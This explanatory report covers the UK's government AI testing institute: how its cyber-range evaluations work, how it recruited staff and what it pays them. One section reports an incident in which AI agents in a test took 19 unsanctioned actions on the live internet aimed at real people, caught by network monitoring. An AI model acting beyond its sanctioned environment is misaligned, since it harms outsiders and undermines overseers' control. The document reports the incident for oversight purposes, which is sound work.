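# Staffing a government AI testing body: recruiting evaluators and the dispute over sociotechnical expertise

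## What does a government AI testing body do, and who does the work?

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that examines frontier AI models and reports its findings to ministers and, usually, to the companies that made the models. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. The body works mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Britain set up the first such body in 2023. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), governments in ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since founded similar ones. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

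The British government announced its AI testing body in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Staff abbreviate both institute names to AISI in their publications. Below, "the UK institute" means the body under any of its four names. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose ministers answer for it in Parliament.

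### Why governments wanted their own testers

Private companies build the strongest models, and in 2023 most testing took place inside those companies. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) objected in its first progress report that unless a neutral third party develops the tests, AI companies risk "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak (2023) used the same phrase seven weeks later in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and gave a reason to distrust companies' own tests: developers have an incentive to build the best model quickest. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), added another problem that probably matters as much. The companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results.

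This argument alone supports outside testers of any kind, including universities and charities. The taskforce began by working with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. One reason for a government in particular to do the testing is that judging how far a model would help someone build a weapon takes knowledge that states guard closely. According to the founding paper, only governments can run such tests.

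A government also needs state capacity, which here means the ability to test AI models itself rather than rely on the companies' word. When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher. Sunak argued for testing first and legislating later, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

The UK institute has a narrow role. It is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on developers' goodwill.

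### One test from start to finish

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a person or a model can attack without hurting anyone. The UK institute built it to represent a small, weakly defended company, and the full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 staff used it to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic.

A testing body first needs access to the model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, eleven countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and by early 2024 the UK institute had tested a frontier model before its release. The terms of access matter as much as the permission, because developers normally fit their models with filters that block dangerous cyber requests, and a tester needs those filters off to find out what the model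 can do. Access also has to continue after the first test, because the developer may go on improving the model. This is work for directors and civil servants who can negotiate, though they need a technical colleague to tell them what to ask for.

Next comes the choice of risk. The founding paper names four areas:

- misuse of models in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry
- harms to society such as manipulation and bias, which call for sociotechnical expertise (knowledge of how a technology and the people and institutions around it jointly produce its effects)
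- weak safeguards, which testers probe by red-teaming, that is, by deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful or forbidden results
- loss of human control over a system

A specialist, such as a security expert for hacking or a biologist for pathogens, knows which of these dangers are realistic and what a real attacker would find difficult. A research scientist then turns the concern into a testable question. For hacking, the UK institute started in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, then moved on to "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because these puzzles test one skill at a time, the scientists wanted to know whether a model could, unaided, carry out the dozens of linked steps across many machines that a real attack requires.

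Building the task takes a cyber specialist, who decides what a plausible company network looks like and where its weaknesses lie, and a research engineer, who makes the task run the same way every time. In The Last Ones, the attacker has to scout the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine, work out how unfamiliar software functions and take data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses the range's data, describes how the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so that a run earns credit for partial progress and a model that fails at the last step scores higher than one that never gets started.

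The engineer's other task is to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to real tools and feeds back the results. It also needs a large allowance of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The UK institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and performance was still improving at that limit. A tester with a worse scaffold or a smaller allowance would have got a lower score from the same model, and might have been wrongly reassured by it. This is the strongest reason for a testing body to pay for good engineers.

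Staff also need a human baseline to interpret a score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a staff estimate of 20 hours for a human to complete The Last Ones. The human times for the institute's separate set of shorter cyber tasks are somewhat better supported. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, staff timed human experts on over a third of those tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and staff have few human timings for them.

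Timing people well takes specific skills. Someone must recruit comparable participants, give them the same instructions and tools, and decide what to do about those who give up. Behavioural researchers are trained to do this, but a good hacker may not be. The need for this training grows in an uplift study, which compares people with and without AI help on the same task. The Last Ones shows what a model does alone, but not how much it would help a mediocre criminal, which a minister might well want to know first.

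The research scientist then has to interpret the results. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, which means that two equally able versions would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

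The scientist also has to say what the test leaves out. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The April failure on Cooling Tower also revealed little about the model's skill with industrial machinery, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

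The last task is reporting the results. The developer needs technical detail, while ministers need a short account that stays accurate when repeated in public. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on the institute's measurements when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later that it was doubling in under five. Civil servants who know how ministers read are good at drafting this short account, but a scientist has to check that the final version keeps the caveats. The founding paper expresses the hope that developers will act on what the testers find, but it gives the institute no means of making them do so.

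### How quickly a test wears out

A testing body still needs its builders after a range works, because new models may solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that staff spent five months building a successor, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. The new network had stronger defences than the previous one and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts.

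The five months of work produced a range that could separate one generation of models from the next, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Still, a body that hires builders for a single project will soon have nothing hard enough to test with. Outside organisations can do some of the work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. Even so, an error in the network's router let the models start with more access than the testers had intended, and the institute had to disclose this alongside the result. Checking a range before use is also skilled work, and it is easy to leave out of a staffing plan.

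### Security, governance and the civil servants

A testing body also needs people to keep its tests from harming anyone, as the UK institute found in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, and no agent broke out of the sealed environment that protects the institute's own systems.

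The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because the institute had no system designed to monitor evaluations as they ran. The security team spotted the problem before the researchers running the test did, which is a decent argument for employing people who monitor the researchers' machines and have no stake in finishing the experiment.

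Research-governance staff instead decide whether an experiment may go ahead and under what conditions. Here the testers had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber filters, both common practice in the field. AISI admits that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Some of the task instructions were also faulty, which made the challenge look impossible by the intended route. However skilled the staff are at machine learning, someone needs the authority to reopen an outdated risk assessment and to hold up a colleague's experiment in the meantime. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute now requires its testers to justify internet access each time, and that it ran the Zero Energy tests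 with the internet off.

This account of the mistake comes from the institute itself, which needs outside checks on its work just as AI companies do. It has said that it intends to have METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review.

An incident like this also creates work for the civil servants who run the institute's programmes. Someone had to notify GitHub, the software-sharing site where some of the activity took place, contact the other people affected and open talks with METR. At other times, the same staff manage budgets under Treasury controls, outside contracts and the rules on conflicts of interest. Hogarth, who came from outside government, wrote in the taskforce's first report that building the civil service team had been as important as building the technical one.

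## How did Britain hire its first team?

The British government set up its taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, which the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* calls start-up funding. It did not yet have researchers to spend the money on. DSIT's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD that April to advise the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, then took over as chair, and 11 months later, by May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Nearly all the public figures on this growth come from Hogarth's four progress reports and his evidence to a House of Lords committee.

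| Date | Technical researchers | Years of frontier AI experience | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | none announced |
| September 2023 | 10 | over 50 | 6 |
| October 2023 | no figure | 150 | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure | no figure |

The taskforce had ten researchers by 12 September 2023, 11 weeks after Hogarth started, according to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). In a written answer that autumn, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister said it had 14.

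The starting figure of one includes only DSIT's own staff. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same Lords hearing that he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth spoke of a lack of expertise in government, because he had been working with government for seven years. He has a point that government had expert advice, but a professor who advises ministers is not free to spend months building and running tests, and the department had almost nobody to do that work.

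### The routes in

Hogarth began recruiting with an open call on Twitter when the government announced his appointment in June 2023. He asked AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch, and linked to a Google form for expressions of interest. Someone with no connection to the taskforce copied the call to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME, posted the form's new address in that thread, *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (2023), on 18 June.

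In September the Frontier AI Taskforce was still using one form for both individual applicants and organisations offering help. Such a form suits a body that does not yet know which posts it needs, because nobody has to write a job description first. But it mostly reaches people who already follow the subject, and someone still has to sort the replies.

Ordinary vacancies followed in the autumn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two, one for a senior research engineer with excellent knowledge of training, adapting or evaluating current models, and one for a senior software engineer to build internal tools when no suitable ones were available to buy. By February 2024 the institute was advertising for a head of engineering and for people to lead its work on cyber risks and on safeguards.

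Senior people are less likely to fill in a form, so Hogarth and Rajkumar also approached candidates themselves. One person they tried to recruit in July 2023 doubted that they would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth (2024) told this story in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, when he announced that Irving was joining as a research director.

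Irving explains his decision in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that technical work close to policy was even shorter of senior people than safety work inside the companies. He also felt uneasy in company jobs, because safety work there can speed up AI progress too. Before accepting, he asked what he would do if other people already had evaluations covered. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. The offer was attractive for a researcher of his standing because he could largely set his own agenda. The institute announced his appointment in February 2024, but he didn't start until April, nine months after that sceptical conversation.

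Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing highly capable AI. The taskforce announced her appointment in October 2023, and by May 2024 she was chief technology officer. Hogarth used such appointments to attract others, telling researchers in February that they could apply to work with Leung, Irving and their colleagues. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he discovered that some researchers were urging their contacts to join without his asking, and that others were using up goodwill with company leaders to help the taskforce.

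Some academics joined without giving up their university jobs. Yarin Gal, who heads a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director in September 2023 and remained an associate professor. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the November summit and went back to academic work and advocacy after about six months. This arrangement brings respected scientists into government quickly because they do not have to resign from permanent posts. However, the institute has to share their time, and the progress reports do not give the number of days either man worked.

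Secondments, or temporary postings from another employer, let people come for a particular job and then return. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had founded, to develop tests of AI's social effects. In May 2024 Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher, joined on secondment to run a grants programme on protecting society from AI risks, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. That month AISI also announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart that would allow secondments between them. It also planned an office in San Francisco, partly so that researchers there could work for the British government without moving to London.

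Outside organisations supplied much of the early expertise. The first six partners, named in September 2023, included the security company Trail of Bits and the research organisation RAND. Heidy Khlaaf, who had headed the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, led Trail of Bits' work on cyber risks. In October the taskforce signed contracts with three more organisations, Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI, according to IT Security Guru (2023). CFOtech UK reports that Faculty was to assess how much a language model would improve the abilities of a novice with bad intentions, which is a question for an uplift study. At the time, the taskforce had perhaps a dozen researchers to cover every kind of risk.

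Apollo Research and OpenMined brought the total to 11 by the end of October. Apollo was to study loss of control, including the possibility that a model only appears to share its developer's aims. OpenMined works on ways to give outsiders controlled access to data and models. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partners, including Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, which were helping to build its tests.

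A partner already has a working team, so it can start long before the institute could hire the same people one by one, but much of what its staff learn stays with the partner. The institute also needs employees who know enough to set the partner's task and notice when the work is poor, so partners can add to an in-house team but not replace it.

None of the four progress reports breaks down the hires by route, so readers cannot tell whether more of the first ten researchers came through the public form or through Hogarth's personal contacts. Another government copying the British method would want to know this.

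### Why the hiring went quickly

Hogarth's contacts and reputation in the field gave researchers reason to take his calls. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI for six years, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). He left other work until later, telling the Lords that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing" and that he had so far spent the money mainly on recruiting researchers. He had no precise headcount in mind. When Baroness Harding suggested that his budget could pay for a lot of researchers, he replied, "How many should we have?" He did not set a numerical target until February 2024, when he aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year.

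The director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Before that, he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth praised his ability to recruit and shape teams, and joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service" himself. The two men probably divided the work, with Hogarth persuading researchers to come and Ilott making sure the department could take them on.

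Direct access to the Prime Minister helped Hogarth, who reported jointly to Rishi Sunak and the DSIT Secretary of State and so could take a problem to the top of government without working up through the department. Sunak also released Ilott from his own office and obtained the access to models that researchers would need to do useful work. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the government access to new models before release.

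Hogarth could therefore tell candidates that he meant to give them the same resources for safety work that they would have at a leading company. His team was also working with No 10's data science unit to provide computing power. But when Sunak announced the deal in June, officials had not settled what "early or priority access" meant in practice. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but dropped the request after the companies refused. In September, Hogarth would not tell TIME what access he had. At least some of the first recruits must have joined without being sure they would get the resources he described.

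The taskforce had to demonstrate AI risks to foreign governments at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November, which gave officials a good reason to settle hiring questions within weeks.

Lawrence supported this sort of backing from senior leaders. He had seen at Amazon that new technology needs executives who understand it. He also said that an organisation that concentrates experts in a central group acquires deep knowledge quickly but has difficulty spreading it to everyone else. DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants, and the first ten researchers went into a single unit.

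The political backing may not fully explain how quickly the team was hired. Hogarth told TIME that a community of researchers had been waiting to do this kind of public service. If he was right, a less well-connected chair might also have recruited the first ten people quite quickly, but then struggled to recruit the next fifty.

The taskforce still had to follow many of the ordinary rules:

- DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, remained the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends its money.
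- The Treasury controlled the taskforce's spending in the same way as the rest of the department's.
- Appointees had to follow DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest, under which Hogarth reviewed his own investments with the permanent secretary.
- Appointees also came under the business appointment rules, which cover the jobs that people take after leaving government.

These rules cover money and conflicts of interest, not recruitment, so they do not show which hiring procedures Hogarth and Ilott shortened. In May 2024 Hogarth mentioned "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" but did not list them, which would have been more useful to other governments.

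### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. He introduced the measure tentatively in September 2023, writing "if this is our metric for state capacity". In October he wrote that he had promised in the first report to hold the team accountable by tracking it, but the commitment in that report was less firm. By February 2024 it was the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. He gave no figure in the May report.

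Suppose the institute must choose between an engineer with two years at an AI company, who would add two years to the total, and a survey methodologist with ten years in her own field, who would add none. If the team already has plenty of engineers and is about to run an uplift study, the methodologist may well be the better choice, but a manager who wanted to raise the core indicator would still hire the engineer. The same problem applies to a biologist or computer security specialist with no background in AI, and to civil servants such as Ilott.

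The progress reports also don't define "frontier AI experience", and they seem to count it generously. If the 168 years reported in February 2024 belonged to the 23 technical researchers, they averaged 7.3 years each. The average researcher would then have started in about autumn 2016, before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The count presumably includes earlier machine learning research, perhaps even doctoral work. That may be reasonable, but the total then depends on small choices about what to include. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, while Irving himself wrote of ten years working on AI and machine learning, a difference equal to the engineer's whole contribution in the example above.

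Even with a clear definition, the total would not measure quality, because two years of designing difficult evaluations count the same as two years of routine engineering. It also does not show how many hours anyone works. A professor with 15 years' experience who comes in one day a week could add as much to the total as three full-time researchers with five years each, and the reports do not explain whether Hogarth adjusted for this.

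The total is a poor guide to retention too. If one researcher with six years' experience replaces another, it stays the same, even though the newcomer has to learn how the tests work. The institute has kept several of its early leaders. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) found Hogarth and Leung still in post in May 2026, and AISI lists Irving as chief scientist. The indicator doesn't show this, and it reveals little about turnover among the engineers below them.

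Despite these faults, the figures show a sharp slowdown. Total experience tripled in the seven weeks before the end of October 2023, then grew by only 12 per cent from November to January. Growth also slowed in absolute terms, from about 14 years of experience a week at the taskforce before the summit to between one and two a week at the institute afterwards. Some of that later growth may not have come from hiring. If time served at the institute counts, 20 researchers staying for three months would account for five of the 18 years gained.

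Hogarth wrote that he had used the months after the summit to consolidate the team around a core research plan. Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined to work on social harms, both left during this period. Irving had not yet started, so he was probably not in the count. Willing recruits may also have been getting scarce. In September Hogarth told TIME that neither his budget nor competition from technology companies had been a barrier to hiring, but by late October he was calling persuading leading researchers his hardest challenge. I would not give this contrast too much weight, since he had also told the Lords in September that hiring was difficult.

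Hiring continued, and the number of technical researchers rose from 23 in February to more than 30 in May. Headcount can grow faster than the team's total years of experience, because junior recruits add few years.

There is still a good case for publishing a measure like this. In September 2023 the taskforce had hardly any test results to show, and it most obviously lacked people who had worked on frontier models. Cumulative years of experience tracked that shortage directly. The figure also took some account of seniority, which a headcount does not, and was simple enough for the public to follow. Hogarth compared his reports to the updates that start-ups send to investors. Because he reported this measure three times, outsiders could see the winter slowdown, which he could easily have hidden behind the announcement of Irving's appointment.

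I think the indicator should have come with figures for full-time equivalent staff, departures and staff by field of training. These would have dealt with most of the problems above, and a personnel office should have them readily available.

Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* (November 2024) reported instead that the institute had evaluated 16 models. That number is closer to what taxpayers are paying for, but it has a similar weakness, because a quick check of a model counts as much as months of testing.

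## How can a public employer compete for AI researchers?

In September 2023 Ian Hogarth told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that AI researchers were "some of the hardest to hire people in the world right now". He said private employers were offering the people he approached ten times as much to stay. He did not name the employers or say whether he was counting company shares, which can make up much of a researcher's pay at an AI firm. The figure is a recruiter's estimate, but even if private employers were offering only five times as much, no British department could have matched them with salary alone.

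### What the institute pays

The UK's AI Security Institute advertised five pay levels for technical staff in 2026. The salaries below come from its *Expression of Interest*, a call for researchers who can build controls for AI agents. The pension column shows the advertised employer contribution, which is 28.97 per cent of each base salary.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
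|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

The technical allowance works like ordinary pay. Staff receive it with their salary and can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. It makes up 39 to 50 per cent of total pay and lets the institute pay a researcher far more than a colleague on the same base salary. The posts are also outside the civil service pay framework for other digital and data specialists.

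The allowance doesn't count towards the pension. A researcher promoted from Level 6 to Level 7 gains at least £10,000 in cash but nothing in employer contributions, because the base salary stays the same. If the institute contributed on the full £145,000, it would pay in about £42,000 a year, roughly twice what it pays now. The pension is still generous, but it probably matters least to researchers in their twenties who expect to stay for two years, and they are the people the institute most wants to attract.

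These salaries have not risen for some time. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an older advertisement copied on IT Jobs Watch, lists the same £65,000–£75,000 for Level 3, with a base of £35,720. The institute has since moved £4,130 from the allowance to the base, which adds about £1,200 to the yearly pension contribution but leaves the total salary unchanged. An older AI Safety Institute advertisement for a post at Levels 5 and 6 offered £105,000 to £135,000. The range was the same in 2026, so the offer is worth less after inflation.

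The UK institute's pay is respectable by the standards of publicly funded research. In November 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent research post at £96,000–£115,000, a range that covers the UK institute's Level 5 and the gap between that pay band and the one below. Universities and charities will seldom hire researchers away from the UK institute by paying more.

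If Hogarth's ratio still held, a recruit at the bottom of Level 3 would be turning down £650,000 from a company, and one at Level 7 would be turning down £1.45 million. These sums are not reliable estimates of 2026 market rates, because the value of a share package moves with the company's valuation and the people Hogarth was pursuing in 2023 were unusually senior. A sound comparison would need offers that the same people had received from the institute and from companies in the same year. The institute's recruiters must see such offers regularly and could publish the typical gap without naming anyone.

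### Why money for computers does not become pay

The government announced £100 million in 2023, but most of the early money was in a budget category that does not normally cover salaries. The taskforce and the institute that succeeded it had £35.5 million for 2023–24. Only 13.4 per cent of this, about £4.8 million, was resource spending, which normally covers salaries. The rest was capital, which pays for lasting assets such as computers.

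If each member of staff costs £150,000 a year, including pension, employer's tax and a desk, the £4.8 million pays for about 32 people for a full year. It pays for 16 people at £300,000 each, or three at £1.5 million each. The £150,000 assumption is fair, since someone in the middle of Level 5 costs about £144,000 at 2026 rates, not counting the desk.

A minister who wants to buy fewer computers and hire more people needs the Treasury's agreement, because computers count as capital spending and salaries as resource, or day-to-day, spending. The Treasury sets each department a separate limit for each, and Parliament approves them separately. Without the need for agreement, departments short of cash would be tempted to pay this year's bills with money meant for investment. A computer is also a single purchase, whereas a new researcher needs a salary every year.

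Government accounts treat research and development as a form of investment, so departments can record some of its costs as capital, perhaps including some researchers' pay. The figure of 32 is therefore only a guide. The limit may not have constrained the team in 2023–24, because it was still forming and few of its researchers drew a full year's salary. It would have done so the next year if the split had stayed the same.

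The institute has more money now. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the American counterpart's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a similar figure of about £60 million.

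Over 100 technical staff at £150,000 each would cost a little over £15 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. Paying each of them £50,000 more a year would add about £5 million before tax and pension costs, or about 8 per cent of the budget. The budget is therefore probably large enough to raise the top salary above £145,000. The more likely constraints are the share of the money that can go on pay and the awkwardness of paying researchers even further above other civil servants.

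In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave only the total, but the number of new hires depends on how long the money lasts and how much of it is for resource (day-to-day) spending. If the money runs for three years and half of it is resource, it pays for about 133 more people at £150,000 a year each. If the resource share is the same as in 2023–24, it pays for about 36.

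The same Budget created new competitors inside government for these people. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving AI agents, and £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds a centre in Manchester to develop talent, which should eventually increase the supply. But for the next year or two, several public bodies will be trying to hire the same biologists and security researchers.

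### How many people work there

DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists over 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI gave the same figure on its website in November 2026. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total in May. Together, these figures would leave almost nobody for the policy, operations and strategy teams that AISI also describes. The newspaper may have mistaken the technical count for the total. Without a reliable total, outsiders cannot calculate what share of the staff are technical.

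The institute grew from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than three times as many by early 2026, though its pay levels barely changed. Competing offers from companies did not stop it from hiring. The headcount does not show whether it hired the people it most wanted, and the search for a new research director suggests that senior people have been harder to replace.

### What draws people besides money

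Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, has given the fullest account of anyone's reasons for joining. But the institute published his essay to attract applicants, and researchers who turned the institute down have no similar reason to explain themselves. Irving had also already worked for companies for years, so his choice is weak evidence of what a new graduate would give up.

**Public mission** mattered a good deal to Irving. He wrote that market forces constantly push company staff to choose speed over caution, and that it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard, The New York Times reported. The article does not give his reasons.

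Companies have a mission to offer too, and many of their safety researchers believe in it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that he believed his employer was trying its best. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned the same week, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A government recruiter can hope to persuade people like Coxon, but the mission alone may not persuade people like Hubinger, who also take the danger seriously but don't consider it a reason to leave.

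The institute can attract researchers by letting them compare several companies' models before release. Early access alone is a weaker draw, because an Anthropic researcher, for example, already works with Anthropic's next model, usually with deeper access than an outsider gets. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview.

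The companies that compete with the institute for staff also control its access to their models. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* recounts a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In reply, a Cabinet Office spokesperson did not deny the report but said that Anthropic and the institute still worked together, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. A candidate who wants to join mainly for the access should ask what the agreements guarantee.

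Computing power is easier for the government to provide, because capital funding can pay for it. The institute promises recruits "ample compute", which may be more than a university group can offer. A leading company can offer more, however. When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed he was giving up most technical safety research, because the companies had the scale and the deepest access to models.

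In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave, Irving called his earlier view "a bad take". Some research does need full-scale training runs or complete access to the inside of a frontier model. But he thought companies had narrowed the range of safety strategies they tried, because their staff drift towards the work companies do best, and because of culture and some groupthink. An outside team could try others. This argument should appeal to researchers with ideas of their own, though it helps to explain only why Irving stayed, since he learned it after he had joined.

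The institute also advertises the freedom to choose research, including "research bets without product pressure", and opportunities to publish it. Senior staff have room to change what they work on. Irving at first spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, but ended with 80 per cent spread across most of the research teams. Companies also publish safety research, and their staff can gain a reputation from it, but the institute has the advantage of having no product to protect. It still can't promise complete openness, because it wouldn't publish a method for extracting anthrax instructions from a chatbot.

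Good colleagues attract others, and Hogarth used his early appointments to recruit more. Irving praised the institute's mixture of machine learning researchers, lawyers, diplomats and civil servants. He consulted many people before deciding, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. Companies can easily match the appeal of working with good machine learning researchers, because they employ far more of the leading ones, but they can't match the lawyers and diplomats.

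A reputation built on a few names is also fragile, because those people can leave. In November 2026 the careers page still carried endorsements from Irving and Yarin Gal, both labelled "Former".

**Influence on policy** is the incentive companies find hardest to copy. Within days of starting in April 2024, Irving was helping with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a summit the next month. In August 2025, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and would divide her time between the two jobs (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025).

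The effect was plainest in November 2026, when the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and gave the institute the job of drafting international standards for discussion. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also spoke to him that weekend, but researchers three levels below a company's head don't speak to the Prime Minister.

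This draw depends on politics, which the institute cannot control. Irving wrote that the room for useful government action seemed to shrink after he joined and then grew enormously. A researcher who joined while it seemed to be shrinking might have concluded that ministers weren't listening and gone back to industry. The case for joining is also weaker for an engineer who likes building systems and cares little about what ministers do with the results.

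### From application to first day

To compete for researchers, a public employer needs jobs they can apply for. On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight roles, but at least four, including the research directorship, were only invitations to express interest. Six weeks later the careers page had no open technical roles. The institute may have been waiting for its new funding or finishing a round of hiring, but a researcher whose company offer is about to expire can't do much with an expression of interest.

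The advertised terms may put others off. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* reproduces an advertisement that asked for a commitment of at least 24 months and part of each week in Whitehall. The older senior post mentioned above was available only for 12 to 24 months, as a temporary job, a loan from another department or a secondment. Short terms suit an academic on leave but are less attractive to someone who would have to resign from a permanent job and move a family to London.

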